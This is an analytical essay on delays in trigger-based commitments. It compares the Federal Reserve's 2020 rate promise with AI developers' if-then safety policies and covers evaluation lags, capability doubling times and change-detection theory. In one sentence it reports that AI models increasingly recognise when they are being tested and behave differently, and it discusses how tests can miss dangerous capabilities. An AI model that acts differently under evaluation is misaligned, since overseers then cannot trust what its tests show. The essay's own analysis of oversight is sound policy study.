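# Lagging Indicators and Delayed Response in Trigger-Based Policy Commitments

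## How trigger-based commitments work and where delay enters

A trigger-based commitment is a promise to take a stated action once a stated condition holds. Central banks, bank regulators and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) all make such commitments, and the action can come late. In September 2020, with its main interest rate close to zero, the Federal Reserve (2020), the US central bank, said it expected to hold the rate there until employment and inflation had both reached stated levels. Inflation passed the bank's 2 percent target in March 2021 and reached 5 percent by October, but the Federal Reserve (2022) did not announce its first increase until 16 March 2022. *Did the Federal Reserve's 2020 Policy Framework Limit Its Response to Inflation?* (Romer and Romer, 2024) examines the bank's statements, minutes and speeches and concludes that policymakers waited partly because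 they felt bound by what they had promised.

### The parts of a commitment

A trigger-based commitment has five parts. The first is the underlying condition, the state of affairs that the promiser cares about. People usually can't observe this condition directly, so the second part is an indicator, an observed quantity or judgement that stands in for it. The third is a threshold, the value or description of the indicator at which the promised action falls due. The fourth is the action itself, and the fifth is the person or body that decides whether the indicator has reached the threshold.

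The Federal Reserve's indicators were a price index and a judgement about the labour market. Inflation had to reach 2 percent and be on course to run moderately higher for some time, and the labour market had to reach "maximum employment", which the bank's own strategy document describes as not directly measurable. The committee that sets the interest rate also judged whether these conditions held, and it had promised to wait until they did. Such a promise can block an early response. Most AI commitments instead require action by the time a threshold is reached, which leaves the developer free to act sooner but does not encourage it to.

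Holden Karnofsky explained the AI version in detail for newcomers in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. He called it "if-then commitments", a term he credits to an earlier paper. He had helped develop the idea the year before with METR, a nonprofit that works on testing AI models, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published similar policies. The general form is that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer must delay releasing or even developing the model until they are.

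In his worked example, the threshold, which he calls a tripwire, is a model's ability to coach a malicious person through making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with a substantial chance of success. He suggests that "substantial" could mean more than 10 percent, and he pictures a person with a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. Once a model can do this, the developer may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice. The developer must also store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run) where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not release the model or even keep it.

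The indicator here is a capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do. Ideally, researchers would give determined novices the model and basic equipment, ask them to build the weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, but researchers can have novices attempt a laboratory task of similar difficulty with a harmless organism, which costs a lot and takes months. Sets of questions about biology or chemistry are cheaper and were much more common when Karnofsky wrote. The result also depends on how hard the testers try, since a model may do better with different prompts or more tools. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently.

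*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) offers a standard for whether a trigger-based commitment has worked: a trigger that the developer specified beforehand, an evaluation result that clearly crosses it, and documented consequences.

### Why anyone makes one

A central bank whose rate is already near zero has little room to cut. It can still lower the cost of longer loans if lenders believe the rate will stay low for years. Publishing the conditions for changing the rate gives them more reason to believe this. This credibility argument works only if the bank would face consequences for breaking its promise.

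A promise also guards against the promiser's later reluctance. An AI developer may find safeguards most expensive just when it has a profitable model ready to sell, and a rule written beforehand makes a retreat visible. In a February 2026 essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky describes the early policies as "forcing functions", meaning that a company that has publicly tied safety to a standard will work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing it. He had not wanted people to read them as a company "binding ourselves to the mast", and by the time he wrote the essay he thought binding promises were harder to get right than he had once supposed.

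People who disagree about when a dangerous capability will arrive can often agree on what safeguards to require if it does, without first settling their disagreement. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, those who expect the capability soon will expect the safeguards soon, while those who think it is decades away will expect to pay for little beyond some testing.

Acting too early can also do harm. Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell warned in August 2021 that if a central bank tightens policy in response to a temporary rise in prices, most of the effect is likely to arrive after the need has passed, and people lose jobs unnecessarily. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI, in which early action may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A trigger is an attempt to settle that dilemma in advance.

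*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that governments should track indicators to structure their judgement, but should not commit to particular responses. Its evidence is that AI systems passed professional examinations and exhausted benchmarks designed to last for years, yet policy did not change dramatically after any single milestone. This is a fair warning about milestones with no commitment attached, but it is less relevant to triggers that come with a stated action and an organisation answerable for taking it.

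### Leading and lagging indicators

A leading indicator tends to change before the underlying condition does, and a lagging indicator changes afterwards. For example, dark clouds are a leading indicator of rain, while body weight is a lagging indicator of diet because it reflects what a person ate in the previous month.

The usual inflation figure lags almost by construction because it compares prices with those of twelve months earlier, so only the latest month it covers is new. According to Romer and Romer, US prices rose at an annual rate of at least 2.8 percent in every month from December 2020, but the twelve-month figure did not cross 2 percent until March 2021. The monthly figure responds faster but is more volatile, so few people would base a commitment on it. The Federal Reserve deliberately preferred slow, solid evidence. Slides by Romer (2024) quote the minutes of the meeting of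 27 and 28 April 2021, where some participants stressed that policy would follow observed progress and not "uncertain economic forecasts".

AI evaluations can lead or lag the danger. A model will probably answer exam questions about viruses well before it can coach a novice through laboratory work, so an easy test gives early warning but also produces false alarms, where the trigger fires although the danger is absent. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, points out that a model that fails an easy test is far from the threshold, but that passing one shows rather little. He therefore proposes "limit evals", the hardest practical tests, such as having the model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. These test for something much closer to the dangerous capability, but they take far longer.

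### The five lags

The total delay is the time from the underlying change to the moment when the response takes effect. It is the sum of five lags:

| Lag | Starts with | Ends with | Older name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observation | the underlying change | a reading that shows it | recognition lag (inside) |
| Confirmation | that reading | acceptance that it is real | recognition lag (inside) |
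| Decision | acceptance | the choice to act | implementation lag (inside) |
| Action | the choice | the response in place | implementation lag (inside) |
| Effect | the response in place | the response working | outside lag |

The observation lag includes the time the indicator takes to respond and the time needed to collect and publish it. For example, the Bureau of Economic Analysis published the inflation figure for March 2021 on 30 April, in *March 2021 Personal Income and Outlays* (2021). The figure was 2.3 percent, up from 1.5 percent in February.

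A single reading is rarely conclusive, and confirming it adds delay. Lumen Learning's textbook chapter *Policy Implications of the Neoclassical Perspective* explains that statistics often take some months to signal a downturn clearly, and a few more to confirm that it is not a one- or two-month blip. Confirmation can also be slow in AI. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests alone do not make a strong case that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results remained ambiguous, in part because such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish.

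The decision lag depends on who decides and how often they meet. Another textbook chapter, *Problems and Controversies of Monetary Policy*, says the Federal Reserve's committee meets eight times a year, so if a reading arrives just after one meeting, the next is six or seven weeks away. Legislatures are much slower. Bengio and colleagues say that major laws typically take years, while AI capabilities improve from month to month.

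A central bank has almost no action lag, because its rate moves when it announces a new one. An AI developer may have to build its response first. Karnofsky's 2026 essay lists what Anthropic had to do to make its models resist "jailbreaks", which are tricks users employ to get a model to break its rules. Engineers had to add filters to the live product and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to help customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide on exemptions, and check that partner companies were running the same filters.

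Monetary policy has a long effect lag. The Federal Reserve steers the overnight rate at which banks lend to one another. When that rate rises, mortgages and business loans become more expensive, households and firms borrow and spend less, and sellers facing weaker demand raise their prices more slowly. Each step takes time. In *The Lag from Monetary Policy Actions to Inflation*, Batini and Nelson (2001) used British and American data from 1953 to 2001 and reaffirmed Milton Friedman's finding that policy takes over a year to have its peak effect on inflation. Friedman's own estimates were 20 and 23 months, depending on the measure of money, and two years is a common rule of thumb. The lag also varies, so a central bank cannot simply act a fixed number of months early. Goodhart's *Monetary Transmission Lags and the Formulation of the Policy Decision* treats this variability as generally accepted.

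The March 2021 inflation figure, the first above target, came out two days after the committee's April meeting ended, and the next meeting was in June. Even if the committee had raised its rate at that meeting, the increase would have had its largest effect after June 2022, when inflation peaked at 6.8 percent.

Economists have long divided these delays into an inside lag, before the policy is in place, and an outside lag, after it. Definitions vary slightly, and Cagan and Schwartz start the inside lag of monetary policy only when the Federal Reserve supplies reserves to banks, and end it when the money stock changes. They warn that a long outside lag can cancel the advantage of a short inside one, and that the longer the lag, the more a policymaker has to rely on forecasts. This is true under either definition, but a promise to act only on observed results rules out relying on forecasts.

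Unlike central banks, which cannot postpone inflation while they wait for data, AI developers can delay a model's release. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the term "control lag" for the case where the interval between consequential changes to AI systems is shorter than the time needed to assess them and respond. It adds that this mismatch does not prove that safeguards fail, because a developer can postpone release until the response is ready. Delay only partly solves the problem, though, since a model can be dangerous inside the company before release, for instance if someone steals it.

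### Three causes of lateness

When people complain that a trigger fired too late, they may mean that the indicator was slow, the threshold was too high, or the decision-maker hesitated. These problems need different fixes, because faster statistics will not correct a misplaced threshold, and lowering the threshold does little if the committee will not act once it is crossed.

Publication lag accounts for only one of the twelve months between inflation crossing 2 percent and the Federal Reserve's first rate increase. Romer and Romer find that both inflation conditions had been met "with room to spare" by mid-2021, but the committee interpreted the remaining condition, on jobs, so ambitiously that it did not consider it met until March 2022. The delay therefore came mainly from where the threshold was set, and AI policies can have the same problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety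 Frameworks* (2025) criticises a policy that halts development only after a model has passed the critical level, because the dangerous model already exists by then, possibly before anyone has detected what it can do.

Decision-makers hesitate for several reasons. They may honestly doubt that action is needed. In 2021 the committee, like almost all private forecasters, expected most of the inflation to pass by itself. They may also want to keep a promise. Money and Banking's *Thoughts on the FOMC's Monetary Policy Strategy Review* argues that policymakers put off raising rates to keep their earlier commitments credible, even after economic conditions had made those commitments obsolete. An escape clause would have let them act before the stated conditions were met, but they never invoked it. Finally, they may want to avoid what a trigger would require of them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s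 RSP v3.0*, one of the justifications for Anthropic's 2026 revision of its policy was that higher thresholds would have set off very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare them reached. Karnofsky, who led the revision, writes that he felt this pressure, though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls.

A vague threshold makes the last two causes hard to tell apart. If the indicator is a published number, anyone can see when it crossed the threshold and count the days until somebody acted. But if the threshold is "maximum employment" or "meaningful assistance" to a novice, and the body that must act also judges whether the threshold has been met, a reluctant body can delay without breaking its promise by finding that the condition does not hold yet. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the threshold was high or the body was stalling.

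## What theory says about the size of the delay

How much a delay matters depends on its length relative to the speed of the underlying change. A month's delay matters little for a quantity that doubles every ten years and a great deal for one that doubles every month.

### Growth during the delay

Suppose a quantity doubles every d months, and the response takes effect L months after the quantity reaches the dangerous level, where L is the sum of the five lags. By then the quantity has doubled L/d times, so it is 2^(L/d) times the dangerous level. This multiple, the overshoot, depends only on the ratio of L to d, and it doubles with every extra d months of delay.

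In an example with invented numbers, an AI developer promises new safeguards once a measure of dangerous capability reaches a set level, and the measure doubles every 4 months. The developer tests every 3 months, so if the measure crosses the level just after one test, the next test starts up to 3 months later. That test takes 1 month, the decision takes 1 more, and engineers then need 4 months to build the safeguards, which work immediately. In the worst case, the total delay L is 9 months and the overshoot is 2^(9/4), or about 4.8. If the crossing falls midway between tests, L is 7.5 months and the overshoot is about 3.7.

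To have the safeguards ready in time, the developer needs an early-warning threshold that starts the process 9 months ahead. This threshold must be 1/4.8 of the dangerous level, or about 21 percent. A threshold at 80 percent would give the developer less than six weeks.

| When engineers build the safeguards | L (months) | Overshoot | Early-warning threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After the decision | 9 | 4.8 | 21% |
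| From the start of the test | 7 | 3.4 | 30% |
| Before any trigger fires | 5 | 2.4 | 42% |

A doubling time of 4 months is realistic for some AI measurements. Researchers often track a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a human expert would need. In a 2026 post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the time horizon for cybersecurity tasks at 80 percent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, its estimate was 8 months. The institute also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks, and two newer models then exceeded its trend for cybersecurity.

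With a 9-month delay, that revision of the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 lowers the early-warning threshold from 46 percent of the dangerous level to 27 percent. A developer that had relied on the older estimate would not have its safeguards in place until the capability had reached about 1.7 times the dangerous level.

Errors in the measured level can matter more than errors in the growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, which would put the overshoot in the example between about 4.1 and 5.7. But a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the test understates the time horizon by that factor,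 the developer loses 1.2 doublings, or nearly five months, of warning.

A test can also stop registering progress before the model reaches the threshold. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that were hard enough. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. If the dangerous level lies beyond what a test can measure, more frequent testing won't reveal when a model crosses it. A model with twice the time horizon also isn't necessarily twice as dangerous, so the overshoot in the measured quantity is only a rough guide to the harm.

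Epidemics are a cleaner example because infections do multiply. *Challenges in control of COVID-19* (Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, 2021) estimated that confirmed cases in Europe doubled about every three days before governments intervened, and that interventions typically took at least nine days to show an effect. In nine days, cases could double three times, growing eightfold. An infected person took about five days to develop symptoms and, in the UK, about five more to reach hospital, where most testing took place. After the UK told people with symptoms to stay at home from 13 March 2020, daily confirmed cases kept growing at the old rate for nine days and rose roughly eightfold.

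Most early papers had put the doubling time at 5 to 7 days, which implied that cases would grow only 2.4 to 3.5 times over the same nine days. *Mechanics of pandemics* presents the same arithmetic in generations of infection. If each infected person infects R others, an intervention one generation late has to control an outbreak about R times larger, and a delay of k generations makes the outbreak about R^k times larger.

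Delay also limits how strongly a policymaker can safely react, since a forceful response to old readings may overcorrect. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* simulated an outbreak that began with 100 exposed people, under a rule that adjusted restrictions to the measured number of cases. When the measurement delay fell from 14 days to 2, the simulated policymaker could react about two and a half times as strongly to the latest count. Cumulative cases fell by 80 percent, and the average level of restrictions fell by 6.7 percent.

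The doubling formula does not suit inflation, which has no steady doubling time. If inflation rises by g percentage points a month, a delay of L months leaves it g × L points above the threshold, so the overshoot grows in proportion to the delay. Much of that delay comes from how statisticians construct the indicator.

### How averaging slows a signal

The twelve-month inflation figure is roughly the average of the last twelve monthly rates, annualized. Suppose prices have been rising at an annual rate of 1.5 percent, and the rate jumps to 5 percent and stays there. After m months, the twelve-month window contains m months at the new rate and 12 − m at the old one, so the figure is about 1.5 + 3.5 × m/12 percent.

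That gives 2.96 percent in the fifth month and 3.25 percent in the sixth, so a trigger set at 3 percent fires on the sixth month's figure, although the current rate passed 3 percent at the start. Publication adds about another month. A larger jump shortens the wait, and with a jump to 8 percent the figure passes 3 percent in the third month. A longer window makes the wait longer. A 24-month average would not pass 3 percent until the eleventh month after a jump to 5 percent.

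A three-month rate would pass 3 percent in the second month, but a brief spike could trigger it much more easily. If prices rose at an annual rate of 1.5 percent in every other month, a single month above 6 percent would push the three-month rate past 3 percent, while the twelve-month rate would require a month above 19.5 percent. A burst of 5 percent inflation that ended after five months would never set off the twelve-month trigger, which is what a central bank wants if it intends to ignore temporary rises.

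The same averaging delays the signal that inflation has fallen. If inflation returns to 1.5 percent after a full year at 5, the twelve-month figure stays above 3 percent for six more months. A central bank that waits for this figure will be late both in raising its interest rate and in cutting it.

### The cost of avoiding false alarms

Statisticians call the general version of this problem "quickest change detection". An observer receives readings one at a time, and the process producing them changes at an unknown time. The observer wants to raise an alarm soon after the change, with few false alarms before it. Gary Lorden, a mathematician at Caltech, proved the central result in 1971. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) reports that much of his early work on the subject grew out of collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

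The standard method is the cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, describe it in a form that comes down to four steps:

1. Write down how likely each possible reading is under normal conditions, and how likely it is after the change.
2. When a reading arrives, divide its likelihood after the change by its likelihood under normal conditions, and take the logarithm. This is the reading's score.
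3. Add the score to a running total. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise the alarm when the total reaches a chosen level.

Before the change, the scores are negative on average, so the reset keeps the total near zero. After the change, they are positive on average, so the total climbs. Without the reset, a long quiet period would build up a large negative total, which new evidence would have to cancel before the alarm could sound.

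Suppose readings vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the change would move their average to 1. The score is then the reading minus 0.5. If the readings are 0.3, 0.8, 1.4, 0.2 and 1.9, the running total goes 0, 0.3, 1.2, 0.9, 2.3. The fourth reading looks normal and lowers the total a little, but most of the earlier evidence remains.

A lower alarm level detects a change sooner but raises the risk of false alarms. Xie and colleagues plot a simulated series whose average moves from 0 to 0.1 at the 500th reading, a change too small to see by eye. With an alarm level of 2, CUSUM detected the change 60 readings after it happened. That delay would be two months for daily data, or one second for a sensor that takes 60 readings a second. An alarm level of 1 would have detected the change sooner, but it gave a false alarm at reading 112.

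Lorden's result quantifies this trade-off. Let γ be the average number of readings between false alarms when nothing has changed, and let D be the information in each reading, measured as the average score after the change. As γ becomes very large, the smallest worst-case delay any method can achieve is roughly ln(γ)/D readings, where ln is the natural logarithm, and CUSUM achieves it. Worst-case delay means the average delay under the least favourable timing of the change and the least favourable earlier readings.

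*Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) explains that an alarm level of ln(γ) is enough to keep false alarms at least γ readings apart on average. After the change, each reading adds an average of D to the total, so the total needs about ln(γ)/D readings to reach that level. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies this formula to detecting where a language model starts making things up. Each token, or small piece of text, carried about 3.5 units of information, so with γ at 100 the theoretical minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens.

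Economic statistics and AI evaluations are usually much less informative than that. With D = 0.5, the value in the example of a one-standard-deviation shift, the delay is about 9 readings for γ = 100 and about 14 for γ = 1,000. If readings are monthly, these settings produce one false alarm every eight years and every 83 years, respectively. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds less than five months to the delay.

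Less noisy readings can save more time than a lower alarm level. In the same example, D is half the square of the shift in standard deviations, so halving the noise raises D from 0.5 to 2. With γ at 100, the delay then falls from about 9 readings to about 2, with no more false alarms. An organisation with a fixed budget may gain more from improving its test than from debating the exact threshold.

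These results assume that the readings are independent, that the observer knows how they behave before and after the change, and that the change is sudden and permanent. The formula is exact only in the limit of very rare false alarms. With γ as low as 100 or 1,000, the true delay can be several readings shorter.

Most of these assumptions fail for inflation and AI capability. Two successive twelve-month inflation figures share eleven months of data, so the second contains little new evidence. Nobody knows in advance exactly how test results will look once a model is dangerous. AI capability also tends to grow instead of jumping once, so the signal is faint at first and stronger later. The formula is still a useful guide to what drives the delay, but it isn't suited to predicting the date of an alarm.

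CUSUM assumes regular readings that would reveal the change, but for AI the right test may not exist. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) represents this problem with a danger scale from 0 to 10, a threshold at 5, and AI models whose danger rises by one point per period. If tests detect danger at a constant rate k per point, the chance that they have still missed the crossing when a model is x points past the threshold is e^(−kx).

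In one theoretical comparison, a strong set of tests detects the crossing after 0.5 periods on average. A weak set, with a quarter of the detection rate, takes 1.5 periods and misses the crossing altogether in just under 10 percent of cases. If the developer has built few tests for dangers above level 6, the weak set misses the crossing 40 percent of the time. Its average lag falls to 1.27 periods, but only because the average excludes undetected crossings. A short average lag among detected crossings is therefore poor evidence that a testing programme works.

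Raising the threshold beyond the well-tested range pushes the chance of a miss above 80 percent, even for the strong tests. Lowering it makes a miss less likely, because testers get more opportunities to notice the crossing before the danger grows. The numbers are illustrative, and the model assumes that tests never give false alarms, so it leaves out the main drawback of a lower threshold.

### Triggers with several conditions

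Many commitments combine several conditions. A trigger that requires all of them fires when the last one is met, while a trigger that requires any one of them fires when the first is met. If three conditions are met in months 3, 6 and 12, the all-of trigger fires in month 12 and the any-of trigger in month 3. Adding a condition to an all-of trigger can delay it but never bring it forward.

A trigger that requires several conditions tends to fire later than a trigger that requires only one of them, even if no single condition is especially slow. Suppose three independent conditions are each equally likely to come true at any time during a year. Each comes true after 6 months on average, but the last of the three takes 9 months on average and the first takes 3. A trigger that requires all three can fire even later if conditions lapse, because all three must then hold at the same time.

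All-of triggers are popular because they make false alarms rare. If each of three independent indicators has a 10 percent chance of a false alarm in a given year, an any-of trigger has about a 27 percent chance of one and an all-of trigger has a 0.1 percent chance. The gap is smaller when the indicators tend to give false alarms together, for instance because they use the same data.

The Federal Reserve's 2020 promise was an all-of trigger, and its employment condition, the last that the committee considered met, set the date.

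A trigger can also combine an all-of rule with an any-of rule. Bartroff and Tartakovsky describe a procedure, designed by Lorden, for choosing between several explanations of the same data. It accepts an explanation only when the evidence favours it strongly enough over every rival, which is an all-of rule, but it stops as soon as any explanation passes, which is an any-of rule. A safety policy could similarly list several routes to a dangerous capability, require strong evidence for any given route, and act as soon as one route meets that requirement.

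### The case for waiting

Waiting can be the right choice when a response is expensive and irreversible and the evidence is still coming in. Economists call the benefit of keeping the choice open "option value".

Suppose a response costs 10 and nobody can recover the money. There is an even chance that the danger is real, in which case the response prevents 24 of harm, and an even chance that it prevents nothing. Acting now is worth 12 − 10 = 2 on average, which is better than never responding. If the truth will be known in a month, someone who waits pays the 10 only if the danger is real, and then gains 14 minus any extra harm h that the delay causes. Waiting is worth (14 − h)/2 on average, so it is better than acting now as long as h is below 10.

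McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, studied when a firm should invest in an irreversible project whose costs and benefits change unpredictably. They found that, for reasonable parameter values, it was best to wait until the benefits were twice the cost. Their earlier working paper, McDonald and Siegel (1982), explains that the rule "invest if benefits exceed costs" is wrong because it ignores the value of waiting. A threshold that looks too high may therefore be a sensible allowance for uncertainty.

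How far this supports a late trigger depends on h, the harm from delay, and on which step is irreversible. The harm can become very large when the danger doubles every few months. A developer that postpones a model's release can still release it later, but it cannot recall weights that it has published or that thieves have copied, so option value favours early caution in that case. The argument for waiting is stronger for safeguards that are expensive to build and have no other use.

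Central banks have a separate reason to want a delay. In *The Zero Bound on Interest Rates and Optimal Monetary Policy*, Eggertsson and Woodford (2003) argue that when the economy needs an interest rate below zero, the central bank should promise to keep its rate at zero for longer than the slump requires.

Their model centres on the "natural" rate of interest, the inflation-adjusted rate at which the economy neither overheats nor slumps. In their main experiment, the natural rate falls unexpectedly to −2 percent and then has a 10 percent chance each quarter of returning to its usual 4 percent. If the central bank aims for zero inflation and will raise its rate as soon as the natural rate recovers, output falls 14 percent below its potential and prices fall at 10 percent a year. People expect prices to keep falling, which makes borrowing expensive even at a zero interest rate, so they spend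 less and prices fall further.

Under the best policy, the bank promises to accept a temporary boom and some inflation after the slump. If the slump lasts fifteen quarters, the bank keeps its rate at zero for five more. The promise helps during the slump because people's spending depends partly on the interest rates they expect years ahead. They also expect higher incomes in the boom, and expected inflation lowers the real cost of borrowing now. The promise therefore removes most of the contraction. On Eggertsson and Woodford's measure, which penalises both inflation and lost output, the damage falls to 0.036 percent of what it is under the zero-inflation target.

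A much simpler rule does almost as well. The bank aims for a fixed price level, adjusted for how far output is from its potential, and keeps its rate at zero until it can reach that level. The damage under this rule is 0.0725 percent of the original, and the bank does not have to estimate the natural rate. This is close to a trigger-based commitment that deliberately delays the rate increase. Some of the delay after a recovery is therefore intended, and measuring policy error from the date of the recovery overstates it.

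The promise helps only if people believe it. Once the slump is over, the central bank has already had the benefit and would rather raise its rate than accept the inflation. If people expect it to do so, the promise does not help during the slump. An escape clause that people expect the bank to use would weaken the promise for the same reason.

The argument also has a limited scope. The only shock in the experiment is a fall in the natural rate, and the bank promises to tolerate inflation of a fraction of a percent a year. The experiment does not include a supply disruption that pushes prices up while the bank is keeping its promise, so it cannot justify waiting through one. It does not support late action by AI developers either. A central bank's promise of delay helps the economy during the slump because people spend more when they expect low rates, but expecting a developer's safeguards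 to arrive late does not make anyone safer today.

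## The Federal Reserve's record, 2020 to 2022

The Federal Reserve wrote its 2020 promise to avoid repeating what many policymakers came to see as a mistake. In December 2015, it raised its rate from near zero when unemployment was 5 percent, because its committee put the sustainable level at 4.9 percent and expected inflation to rise. By July 2019, when the bank began cutting its rate, unemployment had fallen to 3.7 percent and inflation was still below the 2 percent target. Eggertsson and Kohn (2023) trace the new policy to this episode in *The Inflation Surge of the 2020s*. Policymakers concluded that nobody could know in advance how low unemployment could safely go, and that letting it fall too far would add little to inflation.

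### What the committee promised

In August 2020 the Federal Reserve published a new strategy, called average inflation targeting. After a period of inflation below 2 percent, it would aim for inflation moderately above 2 percent for some time, so that the average would be near the target. It would also respond only to "shortfalls" of employment from its maximum level, whereas its 2012 strategy had treated employment above that level as a problem too.

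In its statement of 16 September, the Federal Reserve turned this strategy into a trigger. The committee expected to keep its rate between 0 and 0.25 percent until three conditions held:

| Condition | Wording | Evidence required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employment | "have reached levels consistent with the Committee's assessments of maximum employment" | Observed |
| Inflation so far | "has risen to 2 percent" | Observed |
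| Inflation outlook | "on track to moderately exceed 2 percent for some time" | Forecast |

Only the outlook condition left room for a forecast, so a confident prediction that the labour market would reach maximum employment in three months would not have met the employment condition. Eggertsson and Kohn point out that the committee also deleted a sentence from its July statement that had committed it to assessing "realized and expected" economic conditions.

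In December 2012, the bank promised to keep the rate near zero at least as long as unemployment was above 6.5 percent, projected inflation one to two years ahead was no higher than 2.5 percent, and long-term inflation expectations were stable (Cieslak, McMahon and Pang, 2024, *Did I make myself clear?*). It was free to raise the rate once any one of these stopped being true, whereas the 2020 promise required every condition to be met first. The 2012 promise also gave a number for unemployment, which anyone could check.

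The 2020 version gave only one number, 2 percent. At the press conference after the September meeting, a reporter asked Powell how long inflation had to stay there and what "moderately" meant. He replied that "moderately" meant "not very high above 2 percent" and that the committee was resisting the urge to create a formula. Cieslak and colleagues found that when other officials did give figures for an acceptable overshoot, they ranged from 2.25 to 3 percent.

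Two members voted against the statement. Robert Kaplan, president of the Dallas Fed, agreed with holding the rate until the economy was on track to reach the bank's goals, but wanted "greater policy rate flexibility" after that. Neel Kashkari of the Minneapolis Fed wanted to hold it until core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, had reached 2 percent on a sustained basis, with no condition on employment.

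In December 2020 the Federal Reserve added a second trigger, this one for its purchases of government bonds and mortgage-backed securities, which were meant to hold down long-term interest rates. It promised to keep adding at least $120 billion of them a month until it had made "substantial further progress" towards both its goals. This was an easier test than the one for the interest rate, which required the economy to reach the goals. But policymakers wanted to warn investors well before slowing the purchases, then slow them gradually, and finish before raising the rate. This sequence created an action lag, which central banks normally avoid. Eggertsson and Kohn see no solid economic reason for the sequence. They argue that bond purchases work mainly through the total that investors expect, so the Federal Reserve could have raised its rate while still making the last purchases.

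Both statements allowed the committee to change policy if new risks threatened its goals, but it never invoked this escape clause. The August strategy offered another way out by telling the committee to weigh employment shortfalls against inflation if the two goals conflicted. Cieslak and colleagues argue that the clause in the September statement was hard to use because it looked like boilerplate, unconnected to the promise the committee had just made. Using the strategy's way out would have required the committee to announce that its goals were in conflict, which it had not expected.

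### How economists read the record

Romer and Romer break the new policy into four changes: average inflation targeting, a more ambitious employment goal, the one-sided response to employment, and the move away from acting on forecasts. They ask whether policymakers gave each change as a reason for waiting, and whether it could have been holding the committee back as inflation rose, since a condition the economy had already met could not explain further delay.

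They read the statements issued after each meeting, the minutes published three weeks later, and the bank's twice-yearly monetary policy reports, from just before the new strategy to the end of 2022. They also read speeches by Powell and three other senior officials, including Richard Clarida, who led the work on the strategy. They compare these with the committee's own economic projections and with the data as first published, which policymakers had at the time.

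The method has limits because officials write statements and speeches partly to persuade, and the minutes attribute opinions to "some" or "many" participants without naming them. The Federal Reserve releases full transcripts only after about five years, so Romer and Romer could not use them. A policymaker who would have waited anyway may also cite the promise because it sounds principled. Part of their evidence is that the minutes for June, July, September and November 2021 show almost no discussion of raising the rate soon. Romer and Romer find it hard to see any reason for this except that the committee believed it had committed itself. They acknowledge that the belief in temporary inflation also contributed, but documents cannot show what the committee would have done without the promise.

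Studies of bond prices avoid some of these problems because they use thousands of observations, but Romer and Romer note that such studies cannot show which part of the policy mattered. Cieslak and colleagues combine market data with a documentary account much like Romer and Romer's. Swanson (2024), in *Discussion of Cieslak, McMahon, and Pang*, called that account "anecdotal and informal, but insightful", which also describes most of the evidence of this kind.

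### From the first warning to the first increase

When the committee met in late April 2021, just before the first inflation figure above 2 percent came out, it expected the rise. According to Rev's transcript, *Fed Chair Jerome Powell Press Conference 4/28/21* (2021), Powell told reporters that a transitory rise above 2 percent that year "would not meet this standard". He also thought it unlikely that inflation would rise persistently while many people were still out of work, because the two "tend to move together". At the same meeting, eleven months before the first rate increase, a couple of participants identified the weakness of a lagging indicator, warning that inflation pressures could build to unwelcome levels before they became evident enough to make the committee react.

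By May the averaging goal was no longer an obstacle. Prices had risen at an annual rate of 3.8 percent since the Federal Reserve adopted the goal in August 2020. Even since February 2020, just before the pandemic, they had risen at an average of 2.6 percent a year.

At the June meeting, the latest twelve-month inflation figure was 3.6 percent. The committee's median projection was 3.4 percent for 2021 and slightly above 2 percent in each of the next two years, so its forecast also met the outlook condition for inflation. Most participants thought the risks to their inflation forecasts were on the upside. Many also said the economy was still far from maximum employment. In July they discussed how to slow the bond purchases, and many saw advantages in ending them before the conditions for a rate increase were likely to be met. In August Powell said there was "much ground to cover" on employment.

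When the committee met on 21 and 22 September, inflation was 4.2 percent and unemployment was 5.2 percent. Participants had raised their inflation forecasts because they expected shortages of goods and workers to last longer. Various participants still expected to keep the rate at or near zero for the next couple of years, and the more hawkish ones suggested starting to raise it by the end of 2022. A few days later John Williams, the committee's vice chair, said that demand for workers was very high and that there was still a long way to go to maximum employment.

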